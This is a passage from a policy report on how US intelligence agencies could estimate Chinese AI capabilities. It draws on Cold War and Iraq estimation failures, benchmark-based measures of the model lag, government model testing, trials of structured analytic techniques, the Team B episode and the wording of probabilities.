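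The second overestimate followed the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. In 1958 US agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. They based this estimate on what Soviet industry could produce, because they had little information about what it was producing. The Air Force argued for higher figures and the Army and Navy for lower ones, each in line with its own interests. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

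American U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights together. In September 1961, after further missions, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still above the true number.

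In both cases analysts inferred what a rival had done from what it could do. The Alsos mission, like the Iraq Survey Group in 2003, had to wait for an invasion, so it could not have informed a decision about whether to start a war. Satellites corrected the missile estimate in peacetime, about a year after the first film came back. Agencies that reason from inputs can also guess too low. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date.

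### Could anything settle an estimate of foreign AI?

For AI, satellites could do part of what Corona did, because they can photograph a data centre's power supply, which limits how many chips it can run. Photographs could probably disprove a false claim that China was secretly training a model on ten million chips. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a policy exercise in which the players receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Data centres on that scale would need gigawatts of power and would be very hard to hide. But photographs would not show the decision, the deadline or any sign that the project was working.

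Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but they could not refute what would be the most worrying claim about a rival's AI, that a modest data centre had produced a breakthrough with better methods. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a former member of the Defense Department's leadership similarly contrasted nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and leave traces of radiation, with AGI, which would need computing, electricity and expertise available at dozens of sites around the world.

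The closest equivalent to the Alsos mission would be to obtain the model itself. A spy or a hacker could copy its files without an invasion, and the agency could then test it. This would be much better evidence than any count of chips. But it would not show that the laboratory had no better model elsewhere, and the copy would soon be out of date. Testing is also imperfect. In July 2024 John Beieler, a US intelligence official, told The Washington Times (2024) that there was no good, consistent way to measure the performance of models across the board. Researchers have since built many more tests, and outsiders use them to measure the gap between released American and Chinese models, but they cannot test models they have no access to.

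American companies may also hold some useful evidence. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the September 2026 warning about distillation that Kelley reported. When a Chinese laboratory distils an American model, it has to send that model many questions, which may show which skills the laboratory's own models lack. If the questions suddenly stopped, the reason would be harder to determine, since the laboratory might have moved ahead or merely disguised its questions better.

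Inspections could do more than any of these methods, as they did when inspectors examined the aluminium tubes in Iraq, but no country has agreed to let foreigners inspect its AI laboratories. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which would not require either side to open its data centres to inspectors.

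### The CNAS proposal to track inputs and thresholds

In August 2026 CNAS recommended that the United States develop "a technically sophisticated way" to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier AI systems. Tracking inputs can reveal an effort before it has produced anything, and performance tests then measure what it has produced. A continuous record would also give analysts a baseline, which they lacked for Iraq's tanker trucks.

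One objection is that there may be no threshold worth watching for. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI develops continuously and along many dimensions, so there is no finish line, and that competitors would copy AGI as the Soviet Union copied the bomb. CNAS partly concedes the point, allowing that AGI may arrive without a distinct, observable moment. The objection is strong against a single AGI threshold but weaker against narrower ones, such as whether a system can break into a well-defended network without human help, because testers can check for these one at a time if they have access to the system.

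Thresholds for inputs have a different weakness. Suppose officials set the danger line at 10²⁷ FLOP. In the worked example, the central estimate is less than a third of that, but the high case is more than double it, so an analyst could truthfully write that the rival "could" have crossed the line. Yet the chance that it has is only about 6%, given the assumptions behind the 14-fold range and errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

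Such a number matters more if it might lead to an attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted Stokes as suggesting that a country behind in the race might sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes also asked the government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, including before China had built AGI. He said at an event in September that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said it would be reckless to bomb data centres over how China might later use them.

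Setting the standard of proof early has some merit, because leaders in a crisis will be tempted to lower it. But officials who have agreed on a danger line may treat it as an order to act, and analysts will know that their judgment could trigger action. If the government adopts such lines, it should decide in advance how likely a crossing must be before anyone reports it as a fact.

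## Following foreign technology through public information

Chinese AI companies compete for customers and researchers, so they publish papers, advertise jobs and give away many of their models. Open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public information like this, revealed little about Saddam Hussein's weapons, but it is the main evidence on how good Chinese AI is.

### What the commission recommended

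The WMD Commission thought the agencies needed public information more than ever, because traditional spying was becoming less able to track new technology. The commissioners wrote that advanced research had once required large government facilities, but small groups could now do it in "non-descript office parks or garages". This is only partly true of AI, because a small group can invent a new method but still needs an enormous data centre to train a frontier model.

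In 2005 the agencies had one organisation that specialised in public material, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which reported on foreign newspapers, radio and television. The commissioners recommended creating an Open Source Directorate inside the CIA (Recommendation 9 in their chapter on collection). At a minimum, the directorate would save most of the world's online newspapers and periodicals every day, before they disappeared from the internet. Analysts would then have a baseline when a quiet subject became urgent. Officials could also cite public material to defend a judgment without exposing a spy.

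The commissioners doubted that a new directorate would be enough. Analysts who received secret reports every day too often thought unclassified ones less important, and many could not easily get public material at their desks. The commissioners therefore also wanted perhaps 50 analysts to specialise in public sources and teach their colleagues to find them and judge their biases. They admitted that this would take people from other work and that the directorate might become just one more collection specialty. They hoped that every analyst would eventually use public sources routinely, making both the directorate and the specialists unnecessary.

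### From the Open Source Center to the 2024 strategy

Congress had already urged the DNI, in the reform law of December 2004, to create a centre for open-source intelligence, and gave him until the following June to report his decision. The first DNI, John Negroponte, opened the Open Source Center in November 2005. He placed it at the CIA and built it around the old broadcast service, much as the commissioners had proposed. In 2015 the CIA renamed it the Open Source Enterprise and folded it into a new directorate for digital work. The centre thus lost its separate standing after ten years, even though analysts still preferred secret information.

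In March 2024 ODNI and the CIA published a joint strategy for 2024 to 2026 and called open-source intelligence the "INT of first resort" ("INT" is shorthand for a type of intelligence). They planned to coordinate the agencies' purchases of commercial data, manage collection jointly, adopt new tools and train more specialists. The CIA's director remained responsible for open-source work across the agencies. The bill that the House intelligence committee passed in July also covers open-source intelligence.

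### The argument over a separate agency

Some critics want to take open-source work away from the CIA. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, has argued for a separate open-source agency because organisations built to steal secrets will always put public information second. The record since 2005 supports her argument, because ODNI and the CIA were still promising in 2024 to fix much of what the commissioners had complained about. A separate agency could also do most of its work on unclassified computers, hire Chinese-speaking engineers without waiting for security clearances, and share its findings freely with Congress and allies.

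But analysts who undervalue public material might ignore it completely if it came from a separate agency. Staff without access to secrets would also not know when a secret report contradicted a public one. The commissioners suggested a middle option, a not-for-profit research institute that the agencies would fund but largely not control. It could pay experts more than the government does, and it would challenge accepted views from outside. For AI, the institute looks like the better choice because most of the people who can assess a Chinese model already work outside government. Neither the institute nor a new agency would end analysts' preference for secrets.

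### What the public can learn about Chinese AI

A laboratory's papers often describe a model's size and training in enough detail for outsiders to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and labels that estimate "confident". It labels its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 "speculative". The public knows more about the training compute of some Chinese models than about that of a leading American one.

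Job advertisements and procurement notices are harder to interpret. A company that seeks engineers who can link chips across several data centres may be planning a larger training run, but it may never fill the posts. Chinese government bodies, including the armed forces, also advertise for suppliers. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, examined 343 of the Chinese military's AI contracts to learn what it was buying. A contract shows what the buyer wanted, but not whether the product worked.

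Trade data give a rough idea of which countries have AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Such counts can miss smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. Even so, a ratio of seven to one is strong evidence against any claim that China is secretly building more computing power than the United States.

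Open-weight models are the best public evidence about rival AI programs, because outsiders can try to remove their safeguards and test them with questions the developer has never seen. By contrast, American analysts never had a working Iraqi centrifuge to test.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They take the best Chinese model's score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, or on an index that combines many benchmarks. Then they find how long ago an American model first reached that score. Epoch AI repeats this calculation for every day and averages the results, treating scores within one point as equal. In January 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released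 in March 2023.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with the best closed models on sale. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model replaces Kimi K3.1 Pro.

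For this reason, a lag measured on release day is always shorter than the average lag over all days. If a new leader appears every *T* days and each is *L* days behind when it comes out, the average lag is *L* + *T*/2. With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leader every 120 days, the average is 124 days, or about four months.

The estimated lag also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate covers 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese models were much further behind, whereas Raschka's three-month estimate describes one model on one day. When Epoch compared open-weight and closed models for the period since January 2026, it found an average lag of four months. That comparison is not between countries, but this makes little difference because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

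The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the cyber skills that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

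The choice of test can change the answer even for a single model. The company Artificial Analysis produces one index for comparisons over time, which Raschka used, and another for comparing new releases. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the second index in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Tests also become less useful as models learn to answer nearly every question, so SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* compares the models of each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

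Developers can also train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more capable. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Some benchmarks are also poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

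A careless comparison of two measures can make Chinese AI seem to have advanced suddenly. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking. Axios contrasted this with a US government finding from April that DeepSeek's newest model was eight months behind, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But the two results came from different tests of different companies' models. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the day Moonshot released its weights. The Iraq analysts made a similar mistake about the tanker trucks.

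### The US government's own tests

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but behind the leading American ones. The figure in Axios is based on CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which shows why an independent tester is useful.

CAISI (2026) tested the models on nine benchmarks, chosen in advance so that it could not select favorable results. It used a method from school examinations to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI converted ability into a score on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times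 the odds. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked level with American models only two months old. The company was more modest in its technical paper, where it acknowledged a lag of roughly three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. An analyst could therefore have cited a lag of two, three, six or eight months for the same model, each with a respectable source.

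DeepSeek's model did much worse on the held-out tests, whose questions were not public. It scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a software test that CAISI had written, but 90% against 96% on a well-known set of science questions. DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on public tests, or the public tests may have been too easy to separate the two models. A set of hacking challenges gives some support to the second explanation. CAISI did not list it among the held-out tests, but DeepSeek's model still scored only an estimated 32% on it, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

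In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched the overall ability of an American model released six months earlier and the cyber skills of one released four months earlier. Epoch's figures suggest the reverse, with a longer lag for cyber skills than for overall ability. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, and on 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

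| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
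| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |

### Could China be ahead in secret?

All these figures describe released models, and Raschka cautioned that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. This is true in both countries, and simple arithmetic shows what a secret Chinese lead would require:

true lag = public lag + time US laboratories hold models back − time Chinese laboratories hold models back

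Suppose the public lag is three months and American laboratories hold back a new model for two months. A Chinese laboratory would be ahead only if it had held back an equally good model for more than five months. An analyst who claims a secret lead should have evidence of such a delay and an explanation of why a company competing for customers would accept it. This arithmetic does not apply to a government project that never releases anything, and public tests cannot rule one out.

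A released model can also be weaker than the one in the laboratory. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working cyberattacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both companies had good reasons, but their decisions show that laboratories control what outsiders see and when they see it.

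Laboratories may also stop publishing. In September 2025 Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max model only as an online service, and Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for that model "speculative", as it does for GPT-5. If other Chinese companies did the same, analysts would have to work out why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The Iraq analysts also treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment and were wrong, but Flerov knew what the journals had printed before. An archive like the one the commissioners wanted would let analysts check for a similar change in China, though a company may also stop publishing just to keep its methods from competitors.

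Agencies may give little weight to even good public evidence. An analyst who receives an intercepted message in which a Chinese engineer boasts of a breakthrough may trust it more than the results of a dozen public tests because it is secret, though Curveball's reports were also secret and turned out to be false.

### The CNAS proposals for regular testing

CNAS's *Red Lines* (June 2026) criticises the Commerce Department for publishing only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. CNAS recommends that the department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese system's release, and a report on China's whole AI industry twice a year. It also recommends that the Energy Department run a classified program to test the models as an attacker might, and that the State Department meet allies monthly to share information.

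CNAS argued that the government should judge what Chinese systems can do rather than how far behind they are. It warned that a focus on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. This is good advice, because a model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous even if a better American model exists. Officials can't tell whether a model has that ability from knowing that it is three months behind.

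The 72-hour deadline is harder to defend. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. In three days testers could run automated benchmarks, but they would probably miss abilities that appear only when the model has better tools. They would also be tempted to rely on the developer's own figures. The department could publish a provisional result and correct it later, although the correction would probably get less attention. CAISI has at least become more productive, with three more assessments since June.

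The twice-yearly reports would be more useful for estimates because they would provide a baseline. A fixed timetable would also make it harder for officials to release an alarming assessment just when they needed support for a policy. Classified tests could cover subjects too dangerous to publish, such as help with biological weapons, but outside experts could not check the results. Asking officials to report only on dangers is also risky, because they will look for dangers and find them. To guard against worst-case error, they would also have to report when a model is weaker than its developer's figures suggest, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

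## Alternative analysis and red teams

Analysts can use benchmarks to see how good a released Chinese model is, but they have to interpret scattered evidence about an unreleased one. When analysts interpreted the evidence on Iraq's weapons, they took only one explanation seriously. Intelligence agencies try to prevent this with alternative analysis, much of which follows set procedures called structured analytic techniques. American analysts have used these techniques far more since the Iraq failure, although trials of the best-known one have not shown that it makes judgments more accurate.

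### How the techniques work

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they have taken for granted, then ask what evidence supports each assumption, what would follow if it were false, and whether it used to be true but no longer is. The Iraq analysts assumed that Saddam would have no reason to hide his disarmament. Analysts of a Chinese laboratory might assume that its training methods are no better than those it has published.

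A devil's advocate builds the best case against the prevailing view, whether or not he or she believes it. A red team, in the narrow sense, plays the rival and works out what it would do in the rival's place. Officials also use the term for any group of outsiders who attack a draft judgment. Two competing teams take the same evidence and argue for different conclusions, so that readers can compare the strongest case for each.

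Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, is the most elaborate of these methods. Analysts list every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece fits or conflicts with each explanation, and set aside any evidence that fits all of them equally well. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, they check whether the answer would change if a key piece of evidence were wrong, and note which future observations should change their minds.

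### A worked example

Suppose a water company's meter shows that a district is using 20% more water than it did last week. An engineer considers three explanations.

| Evidence | Burst pipe | New factory, day shift only | Faulty meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flow is up 20% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The rise began on a Monday | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Recorded flow is also up at 3 a.m. | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
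| Water pressure has fallen | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

An engineer who already blames the factory can cite three pieces of evidence, and so can a colleague who blames the meter. But the first two rows fit every explanation, so they should not count. Together, the other two rows provide evidence against every explanation except the burst pipe.

Probability theory gives the exact rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the pipe burst ÷ chance of the evidence if a factory opened)

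Suppose the engineer first thinks a burst pipe and a factory are equally likely. If a burst pipe has a 90% chance of raising the flow at night and a factory has a 10% chance, the night reading moves the odds to nine to one in favour of the pipe. The 20% rise is equally likely under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is one and it does not change the odds.

The formula also includes the starting odds, which ACH leaves out. If new factories were nine times as common in that town as burst pipes, the same night reading would make the two explanations equally likely.

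The WMD Commission found intelligence reports in which analysts cited evidence for one argument without noticing that it also supported the opposite one. For example, the aluminium tubes' suitability for a centrifuge did little to show whether Iraq wanted them for centrifuges or rockets. Their match with Iraq's rockets was much stronger evidence, but a table comparing the evidence with each explanation could not have helped analysts who did not know the rocket's dimensions. Mattis (2016) argued more generally in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* that generic methods cannot replace knowledge of the target or of how reports reach an analyst's desk.

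### Trials of competing hypotheses

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of training in ACH and were told to use it. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. The correct answer was a tribe with a 46% probability, while the largest tribe had a 31% probability.

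Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). The groups were so small that this result is compatible with ACH raising the share of right answers by almost 30 percentage points or lowering it by about 24.

The analysts' written work reveals more than their scores. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the central rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe. Nine trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their tables, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow were consistent. Only three trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 untrained ones. ACH did help in one respect, as 20 trained analysts paid attention to which evidence separated the tribes, compared with eight untrained ones.

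A defender of ACH could object that the puzzle was unlike real intelligence work, since it came with exact numbers and no doubtful sources. Dhami and colleagues replied that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. Their reply does not address the step that might have mattered most on Iraq, where analysts had to think of the right hypothesis themselves and then treat it as a serious possibility. The trial could not show whether ACH helps with that, because the researchers gave the analysts all four hypotheses and so nearly everyone listed them.

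Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that analysts in the same experiment had given for each tribe. ACH did not make these probabilities more accurate. But when the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the error fell by 61%. An agency could do this with a spreadsheet if its analysts wrote down numbers before meeting to agree on a text.

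Other trials have also been discouraging. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) nor the influence of the order in which people see evidence. She noted that many published studies of these biases had used fewer than 50 people. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a larger sample of 227 and made the task more realistic by varying the reliability of the sources. The judgments of people who used ACH were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique.

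There is little evidence on the other techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016) collects the earlier research. In a pair of experiments with military analysts, published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. Studies found that devil's advocates do not necessarily make people rethink a view, and sometimes make them more confident in it. A group may feel that it has considered the objections after listening to a colleague play the part.

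### How much the agencies use them

Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found that 18 of them visibly used a structured technique. These papers generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, most of which assumed that current trends would continue. This is modest evidence for the techniques, since a paper built around alternative scenarios will contain more alternatives. The reviewers did not check whether the papers turned out to be right, and none of the agencies they interviewed routinely measured what the techniques achieved.

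The 18 papers dealt with how a country or movement might develop, and none used a technique mainly to answer a factual question about the present. The size of a rival's training run and the abilities of its unreleased model are factual questions, as were Iraq's stockpiles, so even this mild praise may not apply when the techniques are used to answer them.

The techniques' defenders say they should be judged on more than accuracy, because a table or a list of assumptions leaves a record that others can check. If the Iraq analysts had listed their sources on biological weapons in a table, Curveball's codename would have appeared in row after row. A written record may help the analysts too. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, which combines the results of many earlier experiments, concludes that relying on memory and having to answer for one's judgments probably both affect how much the order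 of evidence sways people.

The British trial weakens this defence but does not defeat it. Nine trained analysts left a record that did not explain their conclusion, which could mislead a reader who trusted it. But the researchers discovered the mismatch because the analysts had filled in a table, and a supervisor could have found it the same way. The defence is good for tables that someone outside the drafting team checks, but very weak for papers that mention a technique without showing the work. Artner and colleagues found that most of the scenario papers in one part of their sample did not explain where the scenarios had come from.

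### The legal duty and the argument over a dissent office

The reform law of 2004 requires the DNI to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies carry out alternative analysis. The WMD Commission advised against relying on a permanent office of dissenters, the obvious way to comply. It expected that an office whose only job was to disagree would lose credibility and then struggle to attract good analysts. It also feared that the office would develop its own biases. The commissioners wanted the DNI to assign red-team and devil's-advocate work case by case, so that nobody would always be the critic. They hoped that, starting with their first training course, all analysts would learn to question their assumptions.

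Some of the commissioners' own evidence supported a standing unit. The CIA already had one, a "red cell" that wrote speculative papers, some of which contradicted accepted views, and the commissioners reported that it had been especially valuable on Libya. Temporary assignments also happen only if someone decides to make them, and before the war the agencies never produced a paper on whether Saddam had disarmed. If fewer than a third of papers showed a structured technique a decade later, the habit of self-criticism did not spread as far as the commissioners hoped.

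A permanent official who must appoint temporary teams would address both concerns, and the law allows it. The official would have to order a challenge to every estimate that might lead to war, even when the analysts all agreed. Britain, which created a challenge team after the Butler Review, faced the same choice.

### Team B

The best-known American red team made an estimate more alarming. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the annual NIE on Soviet nuclear forces understated the threat and asked for a competing analysis. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside groups, the "B Teams", received the agencies' secret data. Two examined technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the Soviet leaders' aims. "Team B"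 usually refers to this third group. Paul Wolfowitz, who was deputy defense secretary when the United States invaded Iraq, sat on its advisory panel.

The group wrote in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies thought. The organisers deliberately chose members known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. After at most twelve weeks, the group concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of relying too much on satellites and other technical sources, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

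Some of the group's reasoning resembles that of the Iraq estimate. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on research into finding submarines without sound, yet the agencies saw no working system. The group wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. It also expected them to build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as they did. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, later judged in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of the group's criticisms were wrong.

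The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) examined the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. The committee thought outside review was a good idea, but that the choice of members had predetermined the result. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the group had turned that year's NIE around "180 degrees". The exercise had more effect on opinion in Washington than on the estimate, and leaks to the press contributed to this. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that the group's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy".

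Moynihan defended the one-sided membership. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 would have needed sceptics of the missile gap. The earlier estimates had also been wrong. Senator Malcolm Wallop recalled that the NIEs first said the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they would not go far beyond it. The group still has admirers. *From the Archives* (2025), published by the nuclear strategy think tank NIPP, maintains that some of the flaws the group identified persist in American assessments.

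Moynihan's argument justifies using committed critics to find weaknesses in an estimate, but not letting them write a replacement. Senator Gary Hart made this distinction when he accepted that worst-case analysis has value but wanted the NIE itself to give the director's best judgment of what was likely to happen. Wallop complained that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right. Team B did badly by that standard, since the agencies' past underestimates did not make its higher figures correct.

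The two technical teams did much better. The Senate committee described give-and-take between them and the agencies, and called their contribution constructive. The technical teams' questions were narrower and easier to check against evidence, whereas almost any Soviet action could support a theory about long-term ambitions.

### A red team for a rival AI program

Red teams can produce a worst-case error even when every member is honest and competent. Suppose three teams independently estimate a rival's training compute, each with the 14-fold range of uncertainty from the earlier worked example, and leaders consider only the highest figure. That figure will typically be about twice the truth, even though no team is biased. Competing estimates improve accuracy only if someone weighs all of them, including the reassuring ones.

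Team B's instructions would be especially dangerous if an agency reused them to estimate rival AI programs. Someone can nearly always make "a good case" that a secret program is more advanced than it looks, because nobody outside can inspect it. A red team should instead have to identify what would have to be true for the draft estimate to be too low and, with equal effort, what would have to be true for it to be too high. It should give each condition a probability and name an observation that would show whether the condition holds.

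A red team also needs a rule about missing evidence. Suppose a hidden frontier model would have a 60% chance of leaving no visible trace, and analysts would certainly see no trace if there were no such model. By the formula above, finding nothing should then cut the odds of a hidden model by 40%. Team B and the Iraq analysts raised their odds instead. Silence can raise suspicion, as it did for the Soviet physicist Flerov, but only when it is more likely with a secret program than without one. A red team that relies on silence should have to explain why it meets that condition.

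The studies of devil's advocates suggest choosing people who really disagree with the draft, and Team B shows the danger of choosing them all from one side. The team should include some members who already think the agencies overrate Chinese AI and others who already think the agencies underrate it. It would also need engineers who have trained large models, people who can read technical papers in Chinese, and someone who knows how the agencies obtained each secret report. Most of the engineers will come from American AI companies, which may benefit from fear of China when they ask for government support or lighter regulation. The agencies should prefer engineers who have left those companies and disclose the interests of those who have not.

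The current DNI also runs the White House's AI policy, so he should not choose the red team's members alone or decide who reads their findings. The congressional intelligence committees could receive the red team's paper unedited, along with a written reply from the analysts who drafted the estimate. Those analysts should be senior enough to argue with well-known engineers as equals. If the two sides still disagree, leaders should see both probabilities and the evidence behind the disagreement. The red team's paper should be clearly marked as a challenge to the estimate rather than a second estimate.

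## Words and numbers for uncertainty

Once analysts have tested a judgment, they still have to tell readers how likely it is to be true. In March 1951 an NIE on whether the Soviet Union and its allies would invade Yugoslavia that year called an attack "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had approved the estimate, and he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and although they had all agreed to the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

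Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). They wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without adjectives. Even Kent had trouble following the chart. It put "probably not" at about 30%, but he told readers that "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym, meant about one chance in four. Colleagues whom he called "poets" accused him of giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. He admitted that the poets had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the analyst conveys it.

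The same problem affected the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), military planners had put the odds of success at around 30%, but the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". The general responsible for the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

### The American standards

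The US agencies now have an official vocabulary. It is part of ICD 203, the directive on written analysis that the DNI first issued in 2007, after Congress had demanded better standards. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has since had minor amendments. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. It also requires analysts to follow nine "tradecraft" standards:

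1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Consider alternative explanations.
5. Address what matters to the reader.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment has changed since earlier papers.
8. Make accurate judgments, and don't avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong.
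9. Use charts and maps where they help.

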